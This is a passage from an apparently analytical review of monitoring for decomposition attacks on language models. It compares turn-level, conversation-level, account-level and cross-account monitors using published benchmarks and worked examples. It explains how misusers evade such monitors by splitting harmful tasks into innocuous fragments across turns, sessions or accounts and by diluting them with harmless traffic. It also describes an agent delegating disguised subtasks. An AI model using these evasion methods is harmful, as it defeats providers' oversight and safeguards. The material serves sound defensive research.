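The third condition is too easy to meet as written, because it requires only that some such function exist. A function that gave every conversation the top score would qualify. In practice, a single *G* would have to cross θ in harmful conversations and stay below it in harmless ones.

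The scores in this example are invented. A user splits a harmful task over six turns, and the reply at turn 5 completes the set of answers. A turn earns a strike if it scores at least 0.5. The sum with decay multiplies the previous total by 0.8, adds the new score, and raises a flag when the total reaches 1. The judge reads the whole conversation so far and raises a flag when its score reaches 0.7.

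| Turn | Score alone | Strikes so far | Sum with decay | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.90 |

The strike count stays at zero, so even a one-strike rule would miss this user. The sum reaches 1 at turn 6, one turn after the critical reply. The judge flags the conversation at turn 5, in time to stop that reply.

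If a student asks six equally sensitive questions about unrelated subjects and the turns receive the same six scores, the sum again ends at 1.02, because it depends only on the scores. A judge could give the student 0.2 throughout because the questions are unrelated. The table assumes that the judge gets both cases right.

Sums also grow with length. With this rate of decay, a steady score of *s* per turn pushes the total towards 5*s*, so a harmless chat that scored 0.25 on every turn would cross the threshold at turn 8. *SafeDream* (2026) deals with this by subtracting a baseline, using a method for detecting changes in a stream of measurements that dates from 1954:

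*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Here Λₜ is the turn's risk score converted to log-odds, and κ is its average value in harmless conversations. The total stays near zero in a harmless conversation of any length. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long harmless stretch cannot offset evidence that comes later, although harmless turns still reduce the total left by earlier evidence.

Averaging the scores is worse than adding them because it gives no weight to persistence. As Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation*, a weighted average can never exceed the highest single score. If the last turn in the example has twice the weight of the first, the average is 0.27. Corll's alternative takes the highest score and adds a bonus for the share of turns that match a list of suspicious phrases. It caught 90.8% of attacks in a set of 10,654 conversations, with a false-positive rate of 1.2%.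 It caught none in two other collections where the attackers used innocuous wording.

Any method that only adds up turn scores can fail this way. It works only if each turn looks slightly suspicious, and a well-chosen fragment may not.

### What conversation length can hide

Mishra and colleagues compared the two approaches on 240 synthetic conversations of eight user turns each. Their score is a weighted sum of three measurements: how far the topic has drifted, how much the model has disclosed about people and organisations, and whether it is refusing less often. The score had an AUC of 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged each full transcript and had an AUC of 1.00.

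The results behind the 0.60 varied widely. The combined score was 0.985 on tasks split into fragments but only 0.159, far worse than guessing, on conversations that gathered personal details about someone. The harmless conversations in that group discussed historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the software counted all the names and places as disclosures. Simple signals were therefore good enough for fragments in this dataset, and the judge's real advantage was on other kinds of conversation.

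A perfect score from a small model also suggests that the test was easy. The conversations came from templates, and in the fragmentation template the last message asks the model to put the pieces together. Someone who combined the answers elsewhere would not send that message. Mishra and colleagues also trained their own small detector, and its AUC fell from 0.993 to 0.829 when they reworded the templates, so it had partly learned the phrasing.

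Length caused a more serious problem in CoSafe, an older dataset of 1,800 conversations. Every gradual attack in it has three user turns and every other conversation has one, so counting turns separates the two classes perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The combined score had an AUC of 0.9999 on this data. When Mishra and colleagues compared the same attacks with 132 harmless conversations that also had three turns, the AUC dropped to 0.08, meaning that the score ranked a harmless conversation above an attack about 92% of the time. The score rose when the topic changed, and ordinary users changed topic more than attackers did.

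They report this themselves and treat the CoSafe result as a warning. The result is a good reason to distrust any conversation monitor that wasn't tested on harmful and harmless conversations of matched length. On a real service, a monitor that partly measured length would share the simple strike count's bias against heavy users.

### A cheap monitor that re-reads the requests

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 harmful tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models. Each task also comes in a version split into subtasks that look harmless. The split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

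Chen and colleagues describe the problem as "surprisingly easy". The defence uses a small language model that reads each new subtask together with all the earlier ones and judges them as a whole. With a carefully written prompt, this monitor had a defence success rate of 93%. It did better than Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by half. It also remained effective when the researchers mixed in many unrelated tasks and searched automatically for ways around it.

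There are a few likely reasons. A model carrying out a subtask has to attend to its details, while the monitor has only one question to answer. The whole plan it reads also fits on a page, since the agent tasks have between three and thirteen subtasks, with a median of seven. And the misuser can't easily leave out the revealing parts, because each subtask is necessary.

A monitor has less to read if it reads only the user's requests. One that rereads the whole conversation at each step reads 1 + 2 + … + *n* messages in a conversation of *n*. That is 28 readings instead of seven for seven requests, and 2,628 instead of 72 for an agent's conversation of 72 messages, including the agent's own messages and the output of its tools.

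All of this assumes that the monitor can see every subtask. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies picture stories whose hateful meaning emerges over several images. It finds that a monitor can stop such stories early with few false alarms, but only if the provider has the full session. The provider of a chat app normally does. On a stateless API, a developer's program can leave out earlier turns, and a monitor that keeps no record of its own then cannot see them.

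### Flags that come too early or too late

DecomposedHarm marks the subtask at which the harmful goal becomes achievable, and credits a monitor for any flag at or before that point. A monitor that flagged the first request would get full credit for that task.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* applies a stricter test. Researchers at the University of Oxford turned the agent tasks from DecomposedHarm into full transcripts of an agent carrying out the work. They added a second kind of attack, in which a harmful instruction is hidden in an email or web page, for a total of about 6,200 transcripts. Each harmful transcript has a marked "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it executes the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

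In one 72-message example about stealing passwords, the window for a useful flag runs from message 25 to message 68. A flag on message 1 would interrupt an agent that had done nothing wrong, and one on message 71 would come after the stolen data had gone.

The researchers tested 17 monitor settings. The table shows four of them on decomposed tasks. All four used Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, with thresholds that allowed a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

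| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message alone | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Full history, intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Full history, agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations picked from the history | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

Of the four monitors, the one that best separated harmful from harmless transcripts had the worst timing. Even the monitor with the best timing placed its first flag correctly only half the time. Almost all the errors were flags raised too early.

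Part of this is due to the scoring method. The second monitor in the table often flagged the user's request, one message before the agent committed to it, which was slightly too early to count. When the researchers allowed a margin of four messages, the scores of the five monitors they checked rose by 14 to 27 percentage points. Many other early flags fell on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. For one of the 21 early flags the researchers inspected, nothing harmful had happened at all.

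Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what the provider does with it. If the provider ends the conversation, the harm does not happen, so the low timing scores understate how much harm these monitors would prevent. If the provider records a strike, timing matters much more, because the user has so far asked only for things that honest people also ask for, and the strike rests on a prediction of what they will ask next. A reviewer who read the conversation might reasonably overturn it. Li and colleagues suggest a middle course: the monitor updates its estimate as related turns arrive and sends the case for review once the evidence passes a threshold. They also want researchers to report the earliest point at which the harmful aim is identifiable, since a flag raised before then is a guess.

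A late flag, by contrast, comes when the evidence is complete, so a strike would be well founded. But by then nobody can take back data that an agent has sent or an answer that a user has read.

The benchmark also includes copies of harmful transcripts that are identical up to the moment when the agent would first commit to harm, but in which it refuses instead. Monitors that judge the agent's actions should not flag these copies, yet on most of the ten models tested they flagged between 28% and 48% of them. A provider might well want to record that a user made such a request. But if each flag became a strike, the count would include many cases in which the agent had already refused.

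These figures are rough. One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and tool outputs. Other models marked where the harm began, and two that labelled the same 40 transcripts chose the same message in only 67.5% of them. The researchers picked the thresholds that gave the best timing on the test data. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the share of first flags inside the window fell by about 12 points on average for the Gemma monitors.

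The 10% limit on false positives is also high for a service where misuse is rare, so a recall of 96% is much less impressive.

### Checking the reply before the user sees it

The same questions can produce detailed instructions from one model and general remarks from another. A monitor that reads only the requests can't tell these cases apart. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, therefore define the moment to intervene by what the user would know after the next reply:

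*t*\* = the first turn at which the conversation, including the reply about to go out, contains enough for a capable person to carry out the harmful aim

Their monitor, TurnGate, reads the conversation history, the new request and the model's draft reply, then passes or blocks the draft. TurnGate itself is a small model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers built 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity, and trained TurnGate on part of them. The harmless dialogues share much of the harmful ones' technical vocabulary. Training rewarded TurnGate for blocking exactly at *t*\* and penalised it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless dialogue.

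The table gives results on dialogues held back from training. "Missed" means the monitor let the reply at *t*\* through. The second row uses the approach of Chen and colleagues, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reading the accumulated requests.

| Monitor | Harmless dialogues passed | Blocked at *t*\* | Blocked earlier | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Accumulated requests, GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
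| Trained on whole-dialogue labels | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

The second row is far from the 93% that Chen and colleagues reported. The tests differ in their tasks, prompts and models, so this isn't a failed replication. The most likely reason for the gap is that Shen and colleagues chose harmless dialogues that closely resemble the attacks and used an attacker that adapts to each answer. Spotting a plan in a list of subtasks seems to be easy only when harmless lists look different.

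The monitor in the third row was trained on whole dialogues with no indication of where the harm begins. It missed few attacks, but it blocked most of them early and also stopped 39% of harmless dialogues.

Shen and colleagues' main comparison does not establish their claim that TurnGate succeeds partly because it reads the draft reply. An untrained GPT-5.2 monitor that also saw the replies missed 79% of the attacks, about twice as many as the one that saw only requests, though it let more of the harmless dialogues through. The turn-by-turn training evidently accounts for much of TurnGate's success, and the comparison includes no trained monitor limited to the requests. The argument for reading replies is still sound in principle, since the harm depends on what the user receives.

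The timing of the check also matters. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that evaluates some replies, such as those late in a conversation, after the user has received them and carries the results into the next turn. The reasoning is that one partly helpful reply is rarely a complete violation but may show where the conversation is heading. This works for the early and middle turns of an attack, but if a reply completes the task, checking it afterwards is too late to keep it from the user.

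TurnGate misses many attacks. The researchers let the attacker respond to blocks by backing up and trying another route, with five more attempts in each round. Attacks succeeded 26% of the time after one round and almost 68% after five. TurnGate was also less accurate on subjects outside its training. When trained only on chemistry, it missed 50% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% when trained on cybersecurity.

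A strike count could help against persistent attackers, who presumably get blocked many times. But TurnGate also blocked 17% of the harmless dialogues in the test. A chemist who regularly had conversations like these could expect three blocks in about 18 of them. The researchers chose the test dialogues to be hard, so most users would be blocked less often.

Another approach is to train the model itself to consider where the conversation is going. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to look for signs of manipulation, such as splitting a task, before each reply. The model then writes out an innocent and a malicious interpretation of the conversation, scores both, and chooses to answer fully, answer cautiously or decline. The average success rate across seven kinds of multi-turn attack fell from 74.9% to 14.5%. The model still complied fully with 93.3% of harmless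 prompts on sensitive subjects, almost the same as before training.

Most of those attacks are forms of gradual escalation and other jailbreaks, so the 14.5% is weaker evidence about careful decomposition. The harmless prompts were also single messages, so they don't test how the model treats a long and honest conversation about a dangerous subject. The middle option is still attractive, because a provider that can respond to moderate suspicion with a more guarded answer has less need to choose between ignoring a user and penalising them.

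### When the conversation starts again

Miah and colleagues also recorded when signs of manipulation appeared. Their model detected at least one sign in 4% of attacks at the first turn and in 85% by the seventh. The evidence was in the accumulated history, which is missing when a new conversation starts.

Suppose the user in the six-turn example opens a new conversation after turn 3. The sum with decay peaks at 0.52 in the first conversation and 0.75 in the second, so neither reaches 1. If each turn has its own conversation, no total exceeds 0.40, and the judge reads only one harmless-looking request at a time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* makes the same point about a program that gives each part of a task to a different agent. A monitor that watches each agent separately has the same problem as one that sees a single message.

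TurnGate and the monitor of Chen and colleagues analyze only one conversation at a time, so both can miss a task split across several, however well they reason. If a user opens a new conversation for every fragment, every message is a first turn. Some fragments from late in a task may look more suspicious than an attacker's usual opening message, so the chance of a flag could be higher than 4%. But unless the provider keeps some record across conversations, each flag will be counted as the user's first.

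## Counting across one account's conversations

When a provider adds up evidence by account, opening a new conversation does not erase earlier evidence. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much a misuser can gain by starting new conversations. It tested nine models on two harmful tasks, already split into subtasks. The simulated attacker succeeded in 18.7% of attempts when one message contained every subtask, in 26% when the subtasks were sent one after another in one conversation, and in 37.4% when each had its own conversation. An attempt counted as a success if it produced half of the items on a checklist, so some successes were incomplete, and splitting made little difference for a couple of the models. On average, though, the models refused less often when they had less of the task in context. An account record can supply the missing context to a monitor or to the model itself.

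### Strikes, excerpts and summaries

Suppose the quiz-show contestant asks about the size, colour and shelf of the prize box in three separate conversations. If her account record holds only strikes, it is empty, because none of the questions breaks a rule. A record that holds excerpts of her most suspicious requests contains the three questions if the software selected them. A summary describes what she seems to be doing, for example "has asked for every feature that identifies the box".

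Reviewers can check the evidence if they have excerpts, but not if they have only a count of strikes. A model-written summary can describe a purpose that no single request shows, but it may be wrong.

Anthropic developed its account-level summaries for a version of Claude that operates a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The click could be part of a software test or one of thousands meant to defraud advertisers. An interaction can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, but its summary is only a few hundred, so one report can cover hundreds of interactions, usually all from one user. The report describes the types of use, assigns a level of harm and cites interactions. If a reviewer finds the report worrying, they read the cited interactions and a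 random sample of others before Anthropic acts.

Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the individual summaries accurate enough for assessing harm. At that rate, a report on 200 interactions would draw on about eight unreliable summaries, which is a good reason to check the original interactions. Sumers and colleagues call the account-level reports highly reliable but don't publish recall or false-positive rates for them.

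Some chat services have a memory feature that stores things like a user's job or favourite food to personalise replies, and users can generally turn it off. A safety record is different because it would be of little use against misusers if they could turn it off.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier conversations that ChatGPT uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says they are not meant for personalisation or long-term memory. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

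These notes change how ChatGPT answers, and OpenAI does not describe them as counting towards a ban. In its own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm, though it doesn't give the starting levels. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A small factual error may not matter much if it only makes an answer more careful, but it would matter a great deal if OpenAI closed accounts based on the notes.

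### Thirty suspicious prompts

Brown and colleagues measured uplift and also tested whether a provider could detect users who split up their biology questions. They started with single prompts. The harmful ones were fragments of the questions that guarded models refuse, and the harmless ones were fragments of questions from WMDP, the older test that the same models answer freely.

Llama Guard 3 could barely tell the attacker's fragments from harmless prompts, with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the prompts raised its AUC to 0.89 for jailbreaks but only to 0.76 for fragments. Even after training on this attacker's fragments, the classifier would therefore rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one about a quarter of the time.

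One remedy is to show the classifier a user's most recent requests together. But the classifier can read only a limited amount of text at once (fewer than 100 requests in this case), so new requests eventually push out old ones. This rolling window worked well when about half of a user's requests were harmful, but failed when many harmless requests separated the harmful ones. An attacker could add harmless requests deliberately, but ordinary use of the service has the same effect.

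Brown and colleagues instead keep a user's most suspicious prompts, however old they are. Their method, which they call a stateful buffer, works as follows:

1. The trained Llama Guard gives each new prompt a score for harmfulness.
2. The account's record keeps the 30 prompts with the highest scores so far, so a new prompt enters a full record only by displacing a lower-scoring one.
3. A second model, the judge, reads the stored prompts together, from most to least suspicious.
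4. The judge labels the user harmful or harmless. If the label is "harmful", the service refuses that user's later requests.

They tried two judges. Llama 3 70B, a general-purpose model, had an AUC of 0.71 without the buffer and 0.86 with it. The trained Llama Guard, which has 8 billion parameters, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. The researchers attribute the difference to stronger models being better at learning from their input, here a list of prompts that may share a purpose. The smaller model's training may also have suited it to scoring prompts one at a time rather than comparing them. However, the trained Llama Guard contributed to the larger model's result by choosing and ranking everything that model read.

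Suppose an account has sent 400 prompts, and 10 of them, evenly spaced, are fragments of a harmful task. A window of the latest 30 prompts would contain 0.75 fragments on average. A buffer of the 30 highest-scoring prompts would contain about three, or four times as many, if the classifier has an AUC of 0.76 and the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. The judge would still have to distinguish those three fragments and 27 harmless prompts from an innocent user's 30 harmless prompts.

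This is probably why false positives remain a problem when harmful requests are rare. Brown and colleagues report that diluting the attack still significantly raised the false-positive rate for every classifier they considered. The provider has to lower its threshold to catch users whose records contain only a few fragments, which also catches innocent users whose 30 most suspicious prompts happen to look bad.

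The buffer is also biased against heavy users. The worst 30 prompts out of 400 will usually look more alarming than the worst 30 out of 50, even if both users are equally harmless. Telling the judge how many prompts the user has sent might help, for the same reason that dividing strikes by requests helps.

The test's artificial design made detection harder in one way and easier in another. All the harmless users asked about biology close to the dangerous kind, so they were much harder to clear than a typical customer. But the researchers seem to have built each harmful user by drawing prompts at random from a pool. A user with 400 prompts, half of them harmful, would have about 200 fragments, while the attack on any one question used at most 12. The results are therefore a better measure of how well the method detects a sustained interest in refused subjects than of how well it detects someone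 reassembling a single task. They also come from snapshots of a user's history, so they don't show whether the user would have been flagged before completing the task.

### Choosing what the judge reads

A buffer of selected fragments can evidently work better than an account's whole history if most of that history is irrelevant, even for a model that can read hundreds of thousands of words. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three monitors on attacks against companies' AI agents, many of them attempts to extract confidential data bit by bit. One monitor judged each session alone, another read the full log, and a third read a buffer of 50 selected fragments. The first two lost about half of their recall when the attacks were reworded so that they could be detected only by considering the sessions together. Only the buffer monitor kept its recall, although all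 three used the same model and the full log fitted easily within the amount of text it could read. The benchmark has only 54 scenarios in each of its two sets and uses one family of models, and Azarafrooz presents it as a first look at the designs rather than a precise ranking.

Any buffer that selects by suspicion can lose a fragment that looked innocent when it arrived. Liao and colleagues propose a defence that selects by relatedness instead. For each new request, their software finds the earlier requests most likely to serve the same purpose, and a judge reads them together with the new one. Ordinary search software looks for similar wording, which would not connect the robot builder's question about batteries to the one about motors, so the researchers trained a small search model on pairs of requests that came from the same task.

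The judge identified more harmful tasks when it was given more related requests. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, recall rose from 52% with one related request to 74% with five, while precision stayed at about 91% to 93%. Qwen3-14B reached only 59% recall with five, although its flags were more often correct. The larger model seems to have flagged requests less readily, so a bigger judge still needs its threshold set.

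Even with 50,000 unrelated requests from real users in the pool, the search's top result belonged to the right task about 96% of the time. That fell to 77% when Liao and colleagues added requests that resembled the new one but came from other tasks. The judge might therefore combine an innocent user's unrelated but similar-sounding requests into a plan that the user never had. The researchers acknowledge this danger and recommend the method for monitoring and for deciding which cases deserve a closer look. The method also requires the provider to keep a searchable history, whereas a buffer needs only 30 prompts per account.

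Magnet, the monitor that Isak and Dressman built, keeps a checklist. Experts list the components needed for each type of attack. After every session, a model reads only the AI's output, on the grounds that a user can lie about their purpose but not about what they received. It then marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). For the quiz, the components would be the box's size, colour and shelf, and the three conversations would produce

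100 OR 010 OR 001 = 111.

The OR operation keeps every 1 that has appeared. Asking about the size again or chatting about unrelated topics for a month adds no new 1s. The monitor flags an account once its conversations together contain a chosen share of the components of any attack on the list.

The next table compares Magnet with two alternatives. The published scores fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, so we can calculate the number of false alarms.

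| What the monitor uses | Attacks caught | Harmless histories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 3 of 168 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 7 of 168 |
| Checklist of components | 75.0% | 6 of 168 |

Looking across sessions made a large difference, but the choice between a buffer and a checklist made very little. The checklist caught five more attacks than the buffer. In a further test, the researchers added many copies of one session to the histories. The buffer's recall fell from 59% to 43% because the copies crowded out other evidence. Magnet's recall varied between 62% and 73%. Extra sessions can never remove a component from a checklist, so that variation must be mostly noise, and it is much larger than the three-point gap in the table.

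A checklist can detect only the attacks that experts thought to include. Checked items also never expire, so a freelance web developer could collect most of the components of a fraudulent website over a few years of legitimate work. In effect, Magnet applies a rule discussed earlier, that the harm lies in having the complete set, and it can't detect whether the user ever put the pieces together.

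### What a flag on an account can justify

Suppose that one account in 10,000 is misused, and that a monitor has 86% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of a million accounts, 100 are misused, and the monitor flags 86 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent accounts, so only about one flagged account in 117 is misused.

The hypothetical monitor is probably much better than the ones in the experiments. Its 86% is recall, a different measure from the buffer's AUC of 0.86. If the judge's scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.86 would give a recall of only about 21% at a 1% false-positive rate, with about 470 innocent accounts flagged for each guilty one. The checklist in the table would do about as badly. About 95% of its flags were correct in a test where half of the histories were attacks, but with one misuser in 10,000 accounts, the same error rates would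 produce about 480 false alarms for each correct flag.

The false-positive rate also depends on how often the monitor runs. The buffer's judge makes a new decision with each request, so it has 400 chances to wrongly flag an innocent user who sends 400 requests. Those mistakes will tend to be correlated, because the stored prompts change slowly, but the share of innocent users flagged at least once will still be higher than the false-positive rate of a single check.

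A flag from the monitor in the example still justifies a closer look, because it raises the probability of misuse about 85-fold, from one in 10,000 to one in 117. But an automatic ban would be wrong more than 99% of the time. Refusing all later requests, as in the last step of the buffer method, amounts to a ban and needs better evidence than such a flag.

A second automatic check would help but would not be enough on its own. Suppose it confirms 95% of the guilty accounts and wrongly confirms 2% of the innocent ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's. About 82 guilty and 200 innocent accounts would remain per million, which a person could realistically review. Without the second check, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 10,085 flagged accounts would need almost 1,700 hours.

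Providers already use some flags in this way. OpenAI escalates cases with signs of serious real-world harm to a more detailed investigation, which considers more context and assesses risk by set criteria. A reviewer can look for what a score leaves out, such as an innocent project that explains all the suspicious requests, or an openly stated purpose like the one in the Russian buyer's briefings. If the reviewer finds a stated harmful purpose, the provider can base a ban on that rather than on the flag.

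### Who is behind the account

Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one stable account, though they recognise that a misuser may use several. Problems also arise when several people use one account, or when the provider knows who the user is but not what they are authorised to do.

Suppose a company's product has 5,000 end users, who all reach the model through one account. The account's 30 most suspicious prompts could come from 30 different people, and the account's checklist would soon contain the components of many attacks that nobody was attempting. A judge that treated these records as one person's work would wrongly report a very alarming user. Counting by end user is better, but a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would still wrongly flag about 50 of them. If one flag were enough to suspend the whole company, hardly any large customers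 would keep their access.

The identifiers that OpenAI asks developers to supply address much of this problem. OpenAI can use them to warn a developer's own investigators about one end user, and the investigators may know that the person is, for instance, a hospital toxicologist. OpenAI still has to trust the developer to assign the identifiers properly. The developer's knowledge matters even more when OpenAI doesn't keep the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews checks across related interactions that would show OpenAI's staff only a risk's category and severity, and leave the customer to investigate the alert and appeal if necessary.

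A family that shares one login has no such identifiers. For example, a nurse might ask about fatal drug doses, her son might ask about fireworks for a chemistry project, and her husband might write angrily about a neighbour. If a summary attributed all of this to one person, it would describe someone with a grievance and an interest in ways to kill. A reviewer might notice differences in spelling or apparent age but couldn't be certain that several people were writing, since one person can write in several styles. A ban would take the account away from all three, while a more careful answer to the next question about drug doses would affect them much less. Mild responses therefore make sense when the provider can't tell how many people use an account.

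A provider may wrongly conclude that a security researcher is misusing the model, even when it has identified the right person and its record is accurate. Someone who tests companies' defences for a living asks for many of the same things as a criminal, and a longer history adds to the resemblance unless it also shows that the work is authorised.

People in sensitive fields may receive most of the false flags. Suppose they hold 2% of accounts, and a monitor wrongly flags 30% of those accounts but only 0.4% of all others. The overall false-positive rate is still about 1%, but that 2% of accounts receives about 60% of the false flags. Azarafrooz reports false alarms separately for ordinary harmless traffic and for harmless traffic that resembles an attack, which would reveal such a difference.

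OpenAI tries to establish authorisation in advance through a reviewed programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Approval applies only to a particular person or service, in a particular workspace or project, using a particular model. If an approved researcher asks the same questions from a personal account, that account has neither the approval nor the history that would explain them.

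## Linking activity across accounts

An account record can't help much if a misuser sends each fragment from a different account. Suppose the quiz-show contestant opens three accounts and uses each to ask one question, about the box's size, colour or shelf. Each account's checklist has only one item marked. A provider that doesn't know the accounts belong together can still notice closely related questions about the same box coming from three accounts.

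Some operators have thousands of accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Hacker News (2026) reported that one network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these exchanges with requests from unrelated customers. There are about 288 million possible pairs among 24,000 accounts, so software has to find the groups of linked accounts.

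*Clio* (2024) describes an early tool that Anthropic built to link activity across accounts. The tool sorts conversations into clusters, and it exposed a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Anthropic banned the accounts. According to Anthropic, reviewers can also trace a suspicious cluster back to individual accounts. But this kind of clustering runs periodically, on past conversations, so it is better suited to catching a spam operation that continues for weeks than a task that someone can finish in an afternoon.

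### Grouping requests as they arrive

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* presents a monitor that does the grouping in real time. Davis Brown, who also led the work on the stateful buffer, developed it with a mostly different team. It handles each new request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
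2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The software compares the vector with the centre of each existing group and puts the request in the closest one. If no group is close enough, the request starts a new group.
4. Each group keeps its most suspicious requests, whichever accounts they came from. The software adds up the highest few scores and checks the total against a threshold.
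5. If the total is high enough, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together with the new one, and decides whether to allow or refuse the new request.

A request that looks suspicious by itself, but not suspicious enough to refuse, also goes to this judge.

With invented numbers, suppose five accounts each send one request to the same group, and the requests score 0.30, 0.45, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.30. If the standard monitor refuses only requests scoring at least 0.8, all five accounts have a clean record. The four highest scores add up to 1.5, so a group threshold of 1.4 would send the case to the judge.

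Adding only the highest few scores prevents a long series of harmless requests from building up to an alarm, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of volume. If a popular, harmless subject attracts 10,000 requests and 1% of them happen to score 0.4 or more, the top four will total at least 1.6. Groups of requests on popular subjects will therefore tend to reach the judge, much as heavy users tend to collect strikes, and the judge has to clear them.

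The grouping is what makes the method affordable. If the service has already received *N* requests and each vector has *d* numbers, regrouping everything for each new request takes on the order of *dN*² calculations. Comparing the new request with every earlier one takes *dN*. Comparing it only with the centres of *M* groups gives a cost per request of

*T* = *c* + O(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *qC*,

where *c* is the fixed cost of the standard monitor, *dM* covers the comparisons and *M* log *M* the sorting of the results. *C* is the cost of the judge, and *q* is 1 if the request goes to the judge and 0 if it doesn't.

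In a hypothetical system with a million earlier requests, 1,000 groups and vectors of 1,000 numbers, regrouping all the requests would take about 10¹⁵ calculations. Comparing a new request with every earlier one would take about 10⁹, and comparing it with only the group centres would take about 10⁶. Using the centres saves computation only while there are far fewer groups than requests, so the software merges groups that repeatedly receive the same traffic.

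The judge uses the most compute per request because it reads several long transcripts, but few requests reach it. In the researchers' simulation, about 99% of requests took hardly longer than they would have with the standard monitor alone, and the remaining 1% took noticeably longer. On a real service, many of those delays would probably affect honest people who work on sensitive subjects.

### Fifty attacks in simulated traffic

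To test the monitor on an attack spread over accounts, the researchers gave a supervising model a cybersecurity exercise. It delegated narrow, disguised pieces to agents in separate accounts and combined their results. The supervisor, OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b, solved none of ten hard exercises alone, but about 37% with help from GPT-5.2 agents. A stronger supervisor, GLM-5, solved 90% with or without disguised help. As in the earlier tests of uplift, splitting the task helped only an attacker who lacked a good model.

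Distribution can also make an attack less likely to succeed. When the researchers let gpt-oss-120b use 20 agents instead of 10, its success rate fell from 37% to 20%. They don't explain the drop, but a weak supervisor may fail to keep track of so many partial results.

A standard monitor caught almost every attack split within one conversation, but only about 20% of those spread across accounts. The researchers then hid 50 distributed attacks in ordinary traffic from coding and web-browsing agents. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

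| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Online stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Online stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Online stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Both monitors used the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every judgement, so the stateful monitor's advantage came from the information the model was given, not from a more capable model. A provider could presumably use a stronger model for the few cases that reach the second check.

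A false-positive rate of 1.47% means 14,700 refusals per million harmless conversations, which is far too many for automatic bans. The standard monitor would refuse just as many at the same setting but catch fewer campaigns, so the comparison favours the stateful monitor. Even the harder test was easier than real use, though, because about one in 100 of its conversations was harmful.

More harmless background traffic made detection harder, and the researchers say it narrows the advantage. This is probably because more harmless requests end up in the same groups as the fragments. The researchers did not test ratios above 100 to one.

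They also report that the stateful monitor detects attacks about 30% earlier. By their measure of the slowest detections, harmful steps before a flag fell from 37.2 to 25.4. However, they counted a missed campaign as detected at its end, and the stateful monitor missed fewer campaigns in this comparison (15% against about 32%). Part of the improvement therefore comes from attacks that only the stateful monitor caught, rather than from earlier flags on the same attacks.

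The standard monitor's results are hard to reconcile. It caught about 20% of distributed attacks in the first test and between 55% and 85% in the second. The second test included other exercises, and the allowed rate of false alarms may have differed. The smaller gap in the second test probably better reflects how much the new monitor adds, because that test compared the two monitors directly.

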